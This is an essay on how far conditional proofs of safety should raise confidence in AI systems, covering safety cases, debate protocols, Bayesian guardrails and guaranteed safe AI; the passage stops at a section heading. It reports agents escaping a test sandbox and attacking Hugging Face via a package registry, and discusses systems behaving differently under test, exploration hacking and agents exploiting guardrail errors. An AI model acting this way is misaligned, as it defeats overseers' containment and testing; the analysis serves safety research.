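# How much a conditional proof of safety should raise confidence in an AI system

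## What a conditional guarantee says and what it leaves open

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a safety property if certain premises hold. Programmers already have such guarantees for a few compilers and operating-system kernels, and a line of research known as guaranteed safe AI hopes to attach them to AI systems. The general form is

A1, A2, …, An ⟹ S

where S is the safety property and each A is a premise: a condition that the proof uses but does not establish. ("Assumption" means the same.) When every premise holds, S holds, with no exceptions. When one of them fails, the theorem gives no information about S either way. The system may still be perfectly safe, but the theorem is no longer a reason to think so.

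People mostly encounter these theorems as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can give a company grounds for releasing a system, or a regulator grounds for allowing the release. Its conclusion is called the top-level claim, for instance "this assistant is safe enough to answer customers' questions at a bank". A theorem can justify one step of the argument. The rest of the safety case has to give reasons for believing A1 to An and connect S, which is written in formal notation, to a top-level claim in ordinary words.

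### Validity, truth and meaning

A reader of the theorem therefore needs to ask separately whether the proof is valid, whether the premises are true, and whether S matches what people mean by "safe", because answering one of these questions doesn't help answer the others.

Validity has become the easiest to settle. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, confidence in its validity no longer depends on whether a human referee was tired or generous.

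The theorem's meaning is harder to check, because no program can do it. Somebody has to write the specification, which is the formal statement of what "safe" means in the theorem. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference of AI scientists, uses the engineers' distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof provides only verification, by showing that the system meets the specification if its assumptions hold. Validation is needed to judge whether the specification captures what people need.

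A specification can easily go wrong even when everyone agrees on what it should say, as an example from pure mathematics shows. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But its variables range over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. The mistake does little harm here because the statement is false, so the kernel will reject any attempted proof. A safety specification that errs in the other direction, by requiring too little, is worse because it may be true and easy to prove, and no error message will appear.

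Readers also can't tell from a label like "checked in Lean" which statement the kernel checked. Buzzard reports on Xena that OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of the papers announces a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4.

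### A premise that mathematicians removed

The truth of the premises remains open. Some premises are themselves mathematical statements, so a later proof can remove them, which logicians call discharging the premise. The clearest example is a test for prime numbers that Miller (1976) published in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality* with a condition that stood for fifty years.

The test starts from a fact Fermat proved. If n is prime and does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. If the remainder is anything else for some such a, n is composite. But some composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, satisfy Fermat's condition for every base a that shares no factor with them, so Miller needed a stricter one. In the version textbooks now give, we write n − 1 as 2ᵘ × v with v odd, then compute the remainders of aᵛ and its successive squares, u numbers in all.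 If n is prime, the list either begins with 1 or contains n − 1. If it does neither, a is a witness that n is composite. For 561 and base 2, the list is 263, 166, 67, 1, so 2 is a witness.

The algorithm tries every base up to 2(log n)², a limit that PrimePages' *Miller's test* credits to Eric Bach. For a 300-digit number, that is a little under a million bases. The algorithm outputs "composite" at the first witness and "prime" if it finds none.

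Only the output "prime" is conditional. The output "composite" needs no premise, because a witness proves that the number is composite. The output "prime" is correct only if every composite number has a witness below the limit, and the proof of that assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly ½. These functions are infinite sums that encode how the primes are distributed among remainder classes. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are distributed regularly enough that the smallest witness cannot be large. The hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so it cannot be proved by checking them one at a time.

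Miller also proved a version of his test that needs no assumption but is far slower. *Miller's primality test* (1979) weakened the premise by showing that the hypothesis is needed only for a special class of these functions. An algorithm from 2002 runs in polynomial time with no assumption, according to Computational Complexity (2004), a blog on the theory of computing. If we assume the hypothesis, Miller's test is still noticeably faster.

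On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, found with the company's AI, Claude, and written as 17 million lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all of it and checked it with two independently written kernels. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports no errors and finds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. For the original Riemann hypothesis, the special case that concerns a single function, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the statement separately from the proof, which again distinguishes meaning from validity.

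One still has to check that the theorem proved is the premise assumed. Miller called his premise the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis", a name many number theorists now reserve for a broader statement that the November proof does not cover. But the appendix to his 1976 paper defines the term for the L-functions of characters, which are the functions in Alpöge's theorem. The theorem therefore supplies Miller's premise, and his argument, unchanged, now proves that his test is fast and correct without any hypothesis.

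This changed little for people who use prime numbers. Sophie Schmieg's short answer on cryptography, in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), is "nothing at all". Programmers had long preferred a randomized version of the test, which needs no hypothesis and has a tiny chance of error. Few number theorists seriously doubted the hypothesis anyway. Removing the need to assume a premise can add only as much confidence as doubt about that premise had taken away.

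### Where risk remains after a safety proof

Mathematicians could remove Miller's premise because it was about numbers. Evidence can make a premise like "next month's users will ask the sort of thing that the testers asked" more or less believable, but no proof can remove it, since a proof about future users would need some other premise about future users. Safety theorems for deployed systems always have premises of this kind, although the statement of the theorem may not list them.

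In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. "Nothing ever escapes from this environment" is a claim about every input and every number of steps, a form logicians call Π₁. A single escape refutes it, and no finite list of passed tests establishes it.

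A proof can cover every run of a system, however long, which the tests could not. It usually does this with an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each of these three facts can be established from the code by looking at one state or one step. Even after a program has accepted such a proof, the deployed system's safety still depends on four conditions that Kang and Kim list.

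- **Soundness of the verifier.** The program that checked the proof must accept only genuine proofs. It is a program like any other, and Lean's kernel had bugs of this sort as recently as 2026. The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers.
- **Consistency of the theory.** The axioms must not contradict each other. For a claim that something never happens, this is all that one has to ask of them. Suppose the axioms proved a system safe and it was not. Then some particular run ends in a violation, and since anyone can trace a finite run step by step, the axioms also prove that the violation occurs. They would then prove a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a residue of trust is unavoidable here.
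- **Adequacy of the definitions.** The specification must mean what people intend by "no escape", or whatever the property is.
- **Fit between model and deployed system.** The proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, and the system that runs on actual servers must be unable to do anything that the model cannot.

Mathematics shares the first three with engineering but not the last, because, as Kang and Kim put it, the zeta function "is not deployed anywhere". They trace the July failure to the last one. The testers had treated the package registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but the registry on the real servers could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof about the testers' model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

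Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything a proof relies on but does not prove, including the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the model of the environment. Some of these are more worrying than others. Every proof in Lean relies on the same kernel and axioms, so thousands of people have a reason to look for faults in them, and logicians have studied the consistency of similar axiom systems for a century. A model of one company's servers does not get this scrutiny, and attackers have every reason to look for errors in it.

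Kang and Kim define assurance as all or nothing, depending on whether a derivation is available. This is reasonable for proofs, but it is a limitation when judging confidence, because a model can fit a deployed system closely or loosely, and a reviewer deciding on a release needs to know roughly which. Kang and Kim's argument about testing is also strongest for claims that something never happens. Many safety claims for AI systems are about how often something happens, and given the right premises, a run of clean tests is evidence about that frequency.

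### An example with three premises

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant and has a theorem in hand. The assistant, by this theorem, produces harmful output on at most 0.1% of requests, provided that

- (P1) requests in deployment resemble the tested ones,
- (P2) the harm checker, a program that labels outputs as harmful or harmless, misses nothing, and
- (P3) the system does not behave differently when tested.

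The theorem bounds the failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn use. It might rest on simple sampling, in which testers draw 3,000 requests at random and the checker flags none of the answers. If the true rate of harm were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no flags would be less than 5%. A real theorem would have to account for that 5%, but this example ignores it so that the premises are the only source of doubt. P1 lets the rate among test requests stand for the rate among customers' requests. P2 lets us conclude that none of the answers was harmful because the checker flagged none, and P3 lets the system's behavior under test stand for its behavior in use.

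At a million requests a day, a bound of 0.1% allows up to a thousand harmful outputs a day. Under the specification, a rude reply and working instructions for a poison each count as one failure. Whether the bound is safe enough depends on the use, and the safety case needs a separate argument that it is.

A machine can check the proof. None of the three premises comes off so well.

The company can partly check P1 by first releasing the assistant to a small group and comparing their requests with the test set by topic, length, language and whatever else it thinks to measure. This check covers only the requests the company has seen, not those from customers who arrive next year or from people who study the assistant for weaknesses and write requests that no tester imagined.

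P2 can also be partly checked by having people reread a sample of the answers that the checker passed. Finding one harmful answer would refute the premise, but finding none in a thousand would not confirm it, because "misses nothing", like "nothing ever escapes", is a claim about every possible output. Rereading can support only the weaker premise that the checker misses no more than some small share, and only for harms that a human reader would recognise.

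P3 is an uncheckable premise, meaning that no available test or observation could show it to be true before the decision has to be made. Testers can only observe the system during a test. They can disguise their tests as ordinary use, but then the argument needs the premise that the system cannot see through the disguise, which is about as hard to establish as P3. After release, the company could compare the rate of flagged answers in live traffic with the rate in testing. But by then it has already made the decision that the theorem was supposed to inform, and the comparison would depend on P2 because it uses the harm checker.

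## What published alignment guarantees assume

The assistant's theorem had three short premises. Published theorems about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, usually have more, and a reader may have to find some of them in definitions and remarks. Three lines of work aim at guarantees for very capable systems: debate between AI systems, Bayesian estimates of harm, and guaranteed safe AI. Tests can fully establish a few of their premises. Many, like P1 and P2, are only partly checkable because tests support just a weaker version. Several, like P3, are uncheckable.

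### Debate

People can't reliably reward an AI system for right answers to questions that are too hard for them to judge. Debate is a proposed remedy in which a second AI system attacks the answer and a human judges the argument. In recursive debate, the first debater splits its claim into subclaims, the second picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can check the disputed subclaim.

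A dishonest debater can win by making an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard to locate. In the standard example, x is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a test like Miller's, so both know that x is composite. The dishonest one claims that x is prime anyway, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and asserts that no interval contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to pick an interval that does contain one. That amounts to factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer, so the dishonest debater wins even though both know the argument is wrong.

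In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the second debater an easier job. The first debater, now called the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error. Human judgment settles the last bet. Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, so it earns almost nothing by hiding the false subclaim.

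The resulting theorem assumes provability and stability. Provability requires that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim. Stability requires that if each subclaim's answer has at most a chance e of being wrong, the main answer has at most a chance ρ × e of being wrong. If each condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds, and neither could do appreciably better.

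Some arguments are much more stable than others. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, someone has to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with twenty steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 20% chance of error in the whole proof.

With ρ = 4, three levels of splitting and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. By the same arithmetic that gave a bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean requests, a developer would need to test about 77,000 questions without a failure to support that figure, and would have to know the right answer to every one. Both conditions can therefore be partly checked in fields where someone can look up the answers. The theorem needs stability only to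 guarantee usefulness. If the prover's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, so people lose a correct answer but do not accept a false one.

The assumption that training converges is harder to satisfy. The theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists, but its proof constructs one by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires already having the right answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked. But this test is unreliable if the estimator is weak, because a dishonest prover could then also earn a high reward.

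The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities when it needed marginal ones. The last three authors found and fixed the error. A reviewer who had gathered evidence for the original premise would have been relying on a false theorem.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) built a safety case around this protocol before the protocol was published. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data center. The top-level claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaged research. It depends on four further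 claims: that training reached an approximate equilibrium, that a system at equilibrium rarely errs, that its error rate stays low in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Developers can check part of the first claim by watching whether rewards level off. If they do, training has settled somewhere, but not necessarily at the equilibrium in the theorem. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. Rewards would level off in that case too. Buhl and colleagues suggest several lines of research, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward falls. But they say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, so developers cannot yet confirm the premise. They call their belief that exploration hacking is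 the main obstacle to convergence "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for evidence blank.

The second claim depends on premises about people as well as machines. Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. Researchers can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, though judges who do well there may do badly on research strategy questions. The structure of debate can also mislead even a perfect judge. A debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Researchers can partly check both premises. The sketch also requires stability, and it gives no evidence for that either.

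To support the third claim, the company keeps training the agent by debate while the agent works. Auditors can check that this training takes place, but its effect on the error rate depends on the first two claims.

The fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad. The safety case then has to show that sabotage would take well over 100 bad actions, even if the agent uses each one as harmfully as possible. Experts can partly check this by looking for shorter routes to sabotage, but they can't be sure of finding them all. The claim also assumes the agent cannot coordinate its errors across runs. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will operate in such forgiving settings, and they conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

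Experiments have so far barely tested these premises. In the studies that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when this gap was small or absent. Most of the experiments used one collection of reading-comprehension questions and split claims only a few levels deep. Instability does the most damage when claims are split many levels deep, because the tolerated failure rate shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level.

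### Bayesian guarantees

A guardrail is a program that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. The estimate depends on a theory of how the world works, and nobody knows which theory is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the highest risk estimate from any theory that is still plausible. If one of the plausible theories is right, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate, even if most of the others are wrong.

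Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicts the data. The simpler of two results assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough observations, the true theory ends up with more weight than any other. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. This product is at least as large as the true theory's, and the selected theory has no more weight than the true one, so it must predict at least as much harm. Its prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed, so nobody using the guardrail can tell whether the bound applies yet.

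The other result drops the assumption about independent draws. It relies on a lower bound on the true theory's weight, which with probability at least 1 − δ never falls below δ times its prior weight. This holds because one divided by that weight behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavorable game, which has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. The guardrail keeps every theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories, and uses the highest risk that any of them predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest predicted risk is at least as high as the true risk.

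Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered. Bad predictions from every theory would refute this assumption, but good predictions so far can't confirm it, because the true theory could still be outside the set. Choosing α in the second result also requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. Developers choose the prior weights, but they don't know which theory is true, so they can't look up its weight.

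These two premises are hard to satisfy together. The natural way to include the truth is to consider every theory that a computer program could express, but more theories leave less weight for each. Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length. A theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, then starts with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. If that theory is the true one, 99% confidence would require α to be below 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost any theory that the data had not flatly contradicted, including theories on which every action is harmful.

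Another premise is that the records of harm are accurate. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts when harm happens and the other predicts when someone records it. No data can favor either theory while the records are accurate, but if the records are ever wrong, the data will favor the wrong theory. This premise is partly checkable, because people can audit a sample of the records, much as they could reread answers to check P2. Finally, nobody can compute the weights exactly for a realistic set of theories. A neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors.

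Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game, running 10,000 episodes for each setting. In each episode, the player chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine's average payout depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all with equal prior weight. Any payout above a threshold blew up the machine and ended the episode.

The player learned as it went, so the observations were not independent draws from a fixed distribution. This violated a premise of the simpler guardrail, which was still overcautious and blocked many safe choices. The guardrail based on the second result blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the player seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and the player often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over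 the theories. With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below about 0.001.

A fourth guardrail was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. The player still died often when the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 10% risk of death, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of death. The limit applied to each action separately, so even the true theory did not keep down the risk over the whole episode, which is what people would care about.

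The experiment did not touch the least checkable premises. The true theory was always among the 1,024, and everyone knew its prior weight.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analyze a planned system called Scientist AI, whose core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data label most text as "someone claimed this" instead of as fact, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating them. Training rewards the Predictor only for matching the Bayesian answer, not for any effect its predictions have on the world. They argue that a Predictor trained this way has no reason to acquire goals, and would be dangerous only if its errors happened to form a harmful pattern.

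The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band. The proof takes a few lines because the dangerous share of the whole can't exceed C × R if no band's does. The theorem requires only that C be finite, but if C is as large as 1/R, the bound is 1 and gives no assurance. The argument for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that R is tiny and C is modest.

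The reason to expect a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous replies to each. If each miss had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this an illustration and rightly do not assume independence in the theorem. A single blind spot for one style of manipulation could produce all 10,000 misses at once, and then the probability might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

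Red-teamers, who deliberately search for failures, could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such searches cannot certify that R is small, and that nobody can compute R or C directly. Testing can therefore refute either premise but cannot confirm it. C depends on the absence of any training signal from consequences. Auditors can check the training code for an explicit signal, but the formal version of this condition is much harder to verify from the Predictor's behavior.

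Two further premises are not part of the theorem. First, the guardrail must keep total risk acceptable over a whole deployment, even if the Predictor is perfect. Many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk, as in the slot-machine game. Developers can partly check this premise for a particular deployment. Second, the theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian answer, given the available data, and not by what would actually happen. It therefore does not need the premise about the true theory, but any conclusion about the actual world requires both that premise and the premise that the future will follow the same causal laws as the past. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

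### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, offers a template for theorems with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on a probability. Unlike the arguments for debate and Scientist AI, this one does not need a premise about how training went, because the verifier examines the finished system.

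The guarantee depends instead on the world model, which should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should also overapproximate, meaning that it should allow everything the real world can do and more. A system that never causes a violation in such a model will not cause one in the real world either. In the Hugging Face incident, a model in which the package registry could send arbitrary requests would have been an overapproximation. The proof of containment would then have failed, warning the engineers.

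The verifier's soundness is the easiest premise to check, since several independent programs can recheck a proof. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no algorithm can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe. For any algorithm that tries, it constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. This does not rule out guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier can be designed to certify only agents that come with a valid proof. Such a verifier would not certify this agent, which would then behave safely, so the developer would lose a safe agent but would not release a dangerous one.

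Critics object mainly to the world model. They argue that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for chemistry or biology, let alone human minds. Even with the rules, a proof would require impossibly detailed measurements of the starting conditions. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, for example, one would have to predict what it does inside a human body over years. Engineers do verify software for cars and spacecraft, but those proofs cover only the software and do not guarantee that the car won't crash.

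Defenders reply that this objection applies to a more ambitious proposal than the actual one. It would be enough to prove, for instance, that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens, rather than that arbitrary DNA is harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise requires a model of the world detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, not a complete one.

The reply is good, but it moves the difficulty into the specification. A theorem about listed pathogens needs only a model of the machine, which engineers can inspect. Whether the list contains every dangerous sequence still depends on biology, and someone may design a pathogen that is not on it. Experts can review a list much more easily than they can simulate a body, so the narrower theorem replaces an uncheckable premise with a partly checkable one. However, the developer can no longer claim that nobody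 can use the machine to start an epidemic.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the world they can put into a formal model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that sound models of physical laws are still hard to construct. It also suggests rewriting some of what an AI system has learned as ordinary verified code. Its analogy is a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method by which they recognize their mother, which shows the limits of this approach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience, and cites work that measures how far such a model departs from the environment. Researchers could then partly check the premise that the model is accurate, at least in the situations where someone has measured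 the error, though the dangerous cases may be outside those situations.

### Premises that are only roughly true

Most engineering relies on premises that are not exactly true. Newton's laws ignore relativity, but engineers can use them to show that a bridge is safe because they know how large the resulting error is and that it hardly affects the bridge. An alignment theorem with roughly true premises could similarly support a claim of safety if researchers knew as much about its errors.

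For some premises, researchers know at least which way the errors go if the premise fails. Unstable arguments make prover-estimator debate less useful, but do not lead it to accept falsehoods. A set of theories that omits the true one is more troubling. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. "Closest" means best at predicting the data overall, so a theory can qualify by predicting ordinary days very well while badly underestimating the chance of a rare disaster.

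A theorem can also be useful before anyone can defend all its premises, because researchers can use it to see where a failure would have to come from. Buhl and colleagues found their main open problems this way. They also hope that several independent arguments, each flawed, could together make a decent safety case, but that depends on how independent the arguments are. Debate and Scientist AI use different mathematics, but both need training to produce the kind of system their theorems describe, and a system that could subvert one kind of training might be able to subvert the other. All three families need a correct account of what counts as a good answer or a harm, and some assurance that the argument covers the relevant part of the world.

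| Premise | Debate | Bayesian guarantees | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have correctly identified good answers or harms | No systematic errors by judges: partly checkable | Accurate records of harm: partly checkable | Adequate specification: partly checkable |
| The argument covers the relevant part of the world | Splitting claims leads to the truth: partly checkable | True theory included, with enough prior weight: uncheckable | World model includes every relevant effect: partly checkable for software, uncheckable for biology and people |
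| Training produced the right kind of system | Equilibrium without exploration hacking: uncheckable at present | For Scientist AI, small R and C: uncheckable, but refutable | Not needed |
| The system stays safe in later use | Continued training keeps errors rare: partly checkable | For Scientist AI, causal laws stay the same: uncheckable | Included in the world model |
| Small risks do not add up to a disaster | Low-stakes setting: partly checkable | Acceptable total risk over a deployment: partly checkable | Depends on the specification |
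| The method itself works | Provability and stability: partly checkable | Good estimates of the weights: partly checkable | Sound verifier: checkable |

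## What probability theory says a conditional proof is worth

A reviewer who cannot establish a premise can still have more or less confidence in it, and the rules of probability determine how much of that confidence carries over to the conclusion. Let S be the claim that the assistant with three premises produces harmful output on at most 0.1% of requests, and let A be the claim that all three premises hold. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of S has two parts:

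P(S) = P(S|A) × P(A) + P(S|not A) × P(not A)

This is the total probability formula, in which P(S|A) means the probability of S given that A is true. A valid proof that A implies S sets P(S|A) to 1, which leaves

P(S) = P(A) + P(S|not A) × P(not A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(S) is at least P(A). Someone who has a valid proof and is 60% confident in its premises should be at least 60% confident in its conclusion. How far above 60% they should go depends on how likely the assistant is to be safe if a premise fails.

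### What changes when the proof arrives

The proof accounts for only part of that 60%, because the reviewer would have had some confidence in the assistant without it. Suppose that before anyone proved the theorem, the reviewer was 60% confident in A, and thought S had a 70% chance of being true if A was true and a 30% chance if A was false. Then P(S) was 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The proof rules out the case in which A holds and S fails, which had a probability of 0.18. The standard rule for learning from evidence, called conditioning, is to delete the excluded case and scale up the others until they add up to 1 again:

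new P(S) = P(S) / (1 − P(A and not S)) = 0.54 / 0.82 ≈ 0.66

The same rule lowers confidence in the premises from 0.6 to 0.42 / 0.82, or about 0.51, because the proof rules out one of the ways A could be true and none of the ways it could be false. This is odd, since a mathematician learns nothing about next year's customers by proving a theorem about the assistant. If the reviewer instead keeps confidence in A at 0.6, the whole 0.18 moves to the case where A and S are both true, and confidence in S rises to 0.72.

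| Case | Before the proof | After conditioning | With A held at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, S holds | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| A holds, S fails | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| A fails, S holds | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| A fails, S fails | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in S | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

### Which update is right

Philosophers have argued about this kind of update for decades, usually using an example from *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981). Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost with her patrol during war games. Half of the territory belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half is divided into a headquarters area and a second company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. In the last message before her radio fails, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory,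 but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

It seems natural for her confidence that she is in Blue territory to stay at 1/2, because the officer said he didn't know. But if she adopts the new probabilities that fit his message and are closest to her old ones, by a standard measure of distance, her confidence rises to 0.532. As the officer's 3/4 is raised toward 1, her confidence rises toward 2/3.

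The officer's message resembles a proof when the probability it gives is 1. "If you are in Red territory, you are certainly in the headquarters area" excludes one of the four areas. Two of the three equally likely areas that remain are Blue, so conditioning also gives 2/3. Van Fraassen acknowledged in a footnote that this agreement might justify the surprising 0.532. Others insist on 1/2, which Douven and Romeijn reach in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* using an established rule for uncertain evidence.

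Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, defend conditioning when the conditional is certain, but they add that people usually learn more than the conditional itself. In one example, taken from Douven and Romeijn, two sisters plan to have drinks at a hotel, and one tells the other that if it rains, they can't. The listener shouldn't conclude that rain has become less likely. Eva and colleagues explain that she also learns that something, perhaps a wedding party, will occupy the indoor bar. The wedding has nothing to do with the weather, and when she conditions on it too, her confidence in rain doesn't change.

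With a proof, nobody has to invent the extra fact, which addresses the objection that people could get whatever answer they like by choosing which facts to include. The reviewer learns that A *entails* S, a mathematical claim that was true or false all along. This is more than learning that, for this one assistant, A doesn't happen to be true while S is false. Suppose the reviewer had given the entailment a 40% chance, and had thought that without it, an assistant with true premises would still have a 50% chance of being safe. These give the original 70%, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the entailment has no bearing on whether the premises are true, or on how an assistant with a false premise behaves, then conditioning on it leaves A at 0.6 and raises S to 0.72. *Probability Update* takes a similar approach to Judy's problem, applying ordinary conditioning to a fuller description of what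 she learned.

For most safety theorems, 0.72 seems the better default. 0.66 would be right if a reliable informant had looked up the facts about this particular assistant and would reveal only that it is not a case of true premises and unsafe behavior. Not everyone divides the cases this way. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, considered the version in which the officer is certain. Eva and colleagues report that Bovens first concluded that Judy's confidence should change and later retracted the analysis. McNamara (2024) still defends the Bayesian rules, using a different theory of what conditionals mean.

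A proof should also sometimes change a reviewer's confidence in its premises, for example when the reviewer was unsure how strong a premise was. If a modest-sounding premise implies an impressive conclusion, the premise is probably stronger than it sounded, and stronger premises are less often true. A hurried reader might take "The harm checker misses nothing" for a routine claim about software quality until they see how much of the theorem depends on it.

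Learning the theorem should also change the reviewer's confidence in the premises when there is direct evidence about S. Suppose testers have found something worrying that is three times as likely if the assistant is unsafe as if it is safe. The theorem should then lower the reviewer's confidence in the premises from 50% to 38%, because A now guarantees S and so evidence against S counts more heavily against A. It should still raise confidence in S from 28% to 46%. If the finding is instead three times as likely for a safe assistant, learning the theorem should raise confidence in the premises from 69% to 74%.

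### Learning a logical truth

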